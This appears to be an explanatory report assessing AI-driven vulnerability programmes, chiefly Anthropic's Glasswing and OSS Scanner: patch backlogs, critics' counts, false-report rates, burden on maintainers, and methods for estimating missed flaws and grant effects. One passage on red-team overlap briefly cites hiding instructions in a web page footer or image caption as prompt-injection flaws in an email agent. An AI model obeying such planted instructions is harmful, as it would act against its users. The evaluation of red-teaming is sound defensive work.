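The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, which was progress. But over those 164 days Anthropic disclosed an average of about 21 flaws a day, while the number of patches grew by about three a day, so the unpatched backlog almost tripled.

The 90-day window explains only part of this. By late August, it had ended for every flaw disclosed by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those first 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely, 61% of the reports would have had no known patch in November.

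Some unpatched reports, however, are false alarms that need no repair, because Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without checking them first. It had sent 1,129 this way by May, and in November they made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. The figures can also understate the remaining risk, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not users install it. Any of the 629 patched flaws could still affect a hospital that runs last year's version.

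Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by tracking each month's reports separately. For example, it could publish how many of the reports sent in June had been patched, rejected or left unanswered after 90 and 180 days. The current totals mix six-month-old reports with day-old ones.

### How critics count the same project

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws, against 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same number and said Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment by publication.

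The 217 fixes come from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard's headline total is 629. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic hides a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, so a repaired flaw may still appear as merely disclosed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes. An increase of 15 in two months seems too small to include all repairs, but it does show how little an outsider can verify.

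The comparison with 37,966 is also misleading because that number includes every crash or suspicion the model produced before anyone checked it, and nobody can patch a flaw they have not been told about. The 5,087 disclosed flaws are a better denominator, and the resulting 12.4% is still low enough to support Garrity's concern about repair.

The "true positive rate", which rose to 94.2% in November, includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the code (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The rate can therefore be higher than the share of findings that gave a maintainer something new to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

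Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matched another of its own findings. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore wasted work. Garrity reads them as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but they are not evidence of that. A flaw that the maintainers already knew about would be counted among the 419 withdrawn findings, which also include reports that Anthropic retracted for other reasons.

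VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but it could also mean that defenders repaired them before criminals discovered them, which is the purpose of the programme. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that other researchers reported, including how quickly users installed the patches.

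Programmes would be easier to judge if outsiders could see more of their data. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that the public should have access to data from AI laboratories' security experiments on open-source projects. It found that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 out of 1,611 ledger entries in the first two months. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed, and Anthropic partly compensates for it by publishing a hash of each hidden finding. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the full report, which lets outsiders later check that nobody rewrote the report. It does not verify the date of discovery, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

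### Partners' results and the effect on risk

Glasswing's partners produced far larger numbers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws in partners' systems between April and July, and 5,500 more from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. People had rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the data came from 33 organisations, and defenders had released over 9,300 patches. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can repair several.

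CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the survey covered only some partners. If this means five times as many flaws, the extrapolation is bold. The 33 organisations found an average of about 3,900 flaws each. The roughly 170 other members would have to average about 3,100, even though most joined only in June and so had less time to search. Organisations with impressive results may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

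Anthropic (2026) made the most useful statement about outcomes at the launch of a new support scheme on 8 October, writing of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A company has little reason to understate its own success, so this deserves more weight than its favourable claims, although the need for more work also helps to justify the new scheme. The statement includes no figure, and it's hard to see how it could, since there is no agreed way to measure cyber risk across the software industry.

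Some narrower outcomes are measurable, such as a reduction in the amount of code an attacker can reach. In a separate study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic argued that hunting for single flaws scales poorly and that defenders should also make this kind of reduction. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that, after Anthropic reported its findings, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, released a version in which people who had not logged in could no longer reach about 20% of the code. Such a reduction covers unknown flaws as well as known ones, and an outsider can check it by examining the program.

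### Two tests of OSS Scanner

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that human reviewers could not keep up, and by October had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's findings to maintainers who ask for them, without a human checking them first.

Penetration testers first assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version, spread over 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* gives the results:

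- 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure
- 11 (11%) were real but duplicated known problems or other findings
- one (1%) was invalid.

Under the dashboard's definition, duplicates count as true positives, so the scanner would score 99%. For a maintainer who wants new flaws to fix, the relevant figure is 88%, which is still very good and better than most human testers would have expected from a machine a year or two earlier.

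The curl project had a much worse experience. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, while nine were still awaiting a verdict. The 19 invalid reports made up 76% of the 25 with a verdict.

Both results can be correct. The testers looked only at findings the model rated high or critical, from many projects, whereas Stenberg looked at one program that experts have examined for decades and that may have few serious flaws left. They also asked different questions, since a tester may count a crash as valid if it is reproducible, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could cause it in normal use, and is better able to judge that. One project isn't enough to establish the scanner's error rate, but it suggests that Anthropic should publish maintainers' verdicts next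 to the testers'.

### Repairs that would have happened anyway

Glasswing's counts include some flaws that other people would have found. In June, VulnCheck noticed several ledger entries whose patches predated Anthropic's report. One involved OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic now counts a patch only if it arrives after the report. This excludes the obvious cases, but the count may still include repairs that a maintainer was already working on when the report came in.

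Mozilla's comparison of two Firefox versions gives a rough idea of what the new model added, but it doesn't isolate the programme's effect, because Mozilla may also have assigned more staff to the search or scanned different code.

Anthropic could have learned more from the way it expanded the scheme. About 50 organisations had access from April, and 150 more joined in June. An evaluator could compare the number of flaws each group repaired in April and May with the number it repaired in the same months of 2025. If repairs tripled in the early group and doubled in the group that had not yet joined, only the difference between those increases should be credited to the programme. The groups differed because Anthropic chose the most important software companies first, so it would be essential to compare each group with its own past.

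### Estimating what red-teamers missed

A red team reports the flaws it found, but the developer also needs some idea of how many remain. The developer can get one by having two teams search the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the email agent, a second team finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 finds are also 30% of the total, so the total is 100:

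40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams know of 58 flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. Eight shared flaws would give an estimate of 150, and 16 would give 75. A standard calculation for these numbers gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130.

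A larger problem is that the two teams may miss the same things. If the agent had another 50 flaws that appear only when it reads Korean, and nobody on either team knew the language, the lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same. But the real total would be 150, and the teams would have missed 92 flaws instead of 42. Two teams that use the same AI model to write their attacks could also share blind spots.

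Differences in how hard flaws are to find also push the estimate down. If an agent has 40 easy flaws that each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 160 hard ones with a 5% chance, each team will find about 28 flaws and the lists will share about ten. The formula then gives roughly 75, when the true number is 200. Both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

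Software engineers have tried capture-recapture for decades. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992) used it on design reviews, in which several engineers separately look for faults in the same document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested several versions against real inspections and recommended one that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

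With an AI model, unlike a design document, it is often unclear whether two attacks exploit the same flaw. If one tester hides an instruction in a web page's footer and another hides it in an image caption, staff could count one flaw or two. A strict rule for what counts as the same flaw produces fewer matches and a higher estimate. The estimate will also be too high if the developer has one team test email and the other test calendars, since their lists can hardly overlap.

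The developer should therefore treat the result as a likely minimum when both teams have had the same task. It should choose teams with different languages, tools and training, and it must keep their lists separate until both have finished and record who found what. The developer can also plant flaws in advance, as DARPA did in its contest, and count how many the teams miss, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

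### Comparing applicants near a funding cut-off

Comparing funded teams with rejected ones overstates the effect of a research grant, because a good funder picks teams that would have done better anyway. If 80% of funded teams publish a useful tool and 30% of rejected teams do, the gap reflects both the money and the funder's selection.

Comparing teams just above and just below a funding cut-off can help show whether grants make a difference. Suppose reviewers score every proposal out of 100 and the budget runs out at 70. A team with 71 and a team with 69 are almost equally promising, and a different reviewer might have reversed their order, but only the first gets a grant. If teams just above the line then do much better than teams just below it, the grant is the most likely reason.

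*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used this method to study the US Department of Energy's research grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top. Howell compared the companies on either side of the cutoff. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for companies short of money. Howell concluded that the grants worked mainly by paying for prototypes, and that the prestige of winning probably did not explain the result.

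If security grants work like grants to energy start-ups, the same award will change less at a well-funded company such as Socket than at a small laboratory. The comparison is limited, because energy start-ups differ from security researchers and venture capital is a poor measure of how well a defence against prompt injection works.

To repeat Howell's comparison, a developer would have to keep:

- each reviewer's score, recorded before the funding decision
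- the cut-off in each round, and the reason for every exception to it
- the amount each team requested and received, with revised proposals linked to the original
- the later work of both funded and rejected teams, including papers, tools and repaired flaws
- any money that rejected teams obtained elsewhere.

OpenAI has not said whether it has any of these records. It reads proposals as they arrive, so there may be no cut-off, but it could create one by grouping proposals into quarterly rounds. Following rejected teams would also require their consent, which OpenAI could request with a checkbox on the application form.

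The 28 projects that OpenAI had funded by March 2025 are too few to show much about whether the grants worked, even with perfect records. Suppose that 50% of comparable unfunded teams produce a useful tool and that a grant raises this to 70%, which would be a large effect. With 28 teams in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. An evaluator would detect the effect in only about a third of such studies, and would need more than 90 teams in each group to detect it in 80% of them. Comparing teams just above and just below a funding cut-off is even less precise, because it uses only the teams near the line. With ten teams on each side, the margin would be over 40 points. Howell, who used this method, had thousands of applicants.

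Small credit awards would be much easier to study because they attract many applicants. Anthropic could choose 400 eligible applicants of similar quality, give its usual $1,000 award to 200 of them by lottery, and check a year later what all 400 had produced. The credits would cost $200,000 at list price, and the margin of error would fall to about nine percentage points. A lottery also avoids the argument about whether reviewers' scores were fair, but some good applicants would lose by chance.

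### The cost to maintainers

A programme can look efficient because somebody else does part of the work. By May, several open-source maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic's direct reports illustrate how the work of checking shifts to maintainers. If a maintainer needs two hours to check each one, the 3,225 direct reports on the November dashboard would take 6,450 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. At $75 an hour, that is about $484,000 of labour. The hours and the wage are assumptions, and a good report takes less time. Anthropic bears the cost when a security firm checks a report, but a volunteer usually bears it when the report goes out unchecked.

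On the same assumption, Stenberg's 25 verdicts took 50 hours and confirmed six low-severity flaws, which is more than eight hours per flaw before anyone wrote a patch. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was much happier. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

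Anthropic has tried to limit the burden. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and Help Net Security notes that OSS Scanner is meant for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. Projects can pause the reports or leave, and unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline. Anthropic's donations to open-source foundations may pay for some of the extra work, though that money does not automatically reach the person who reads the reports.

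These rules protect overloaded maintainers from the scanner, but they also make the projects with the fewest volunteers the least likely to benefit from it. To help those projects, a developer would have to pay people to check the findings and write the patches. It could judge the result by how many hours maintainers spend on each repaired flaw, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes.
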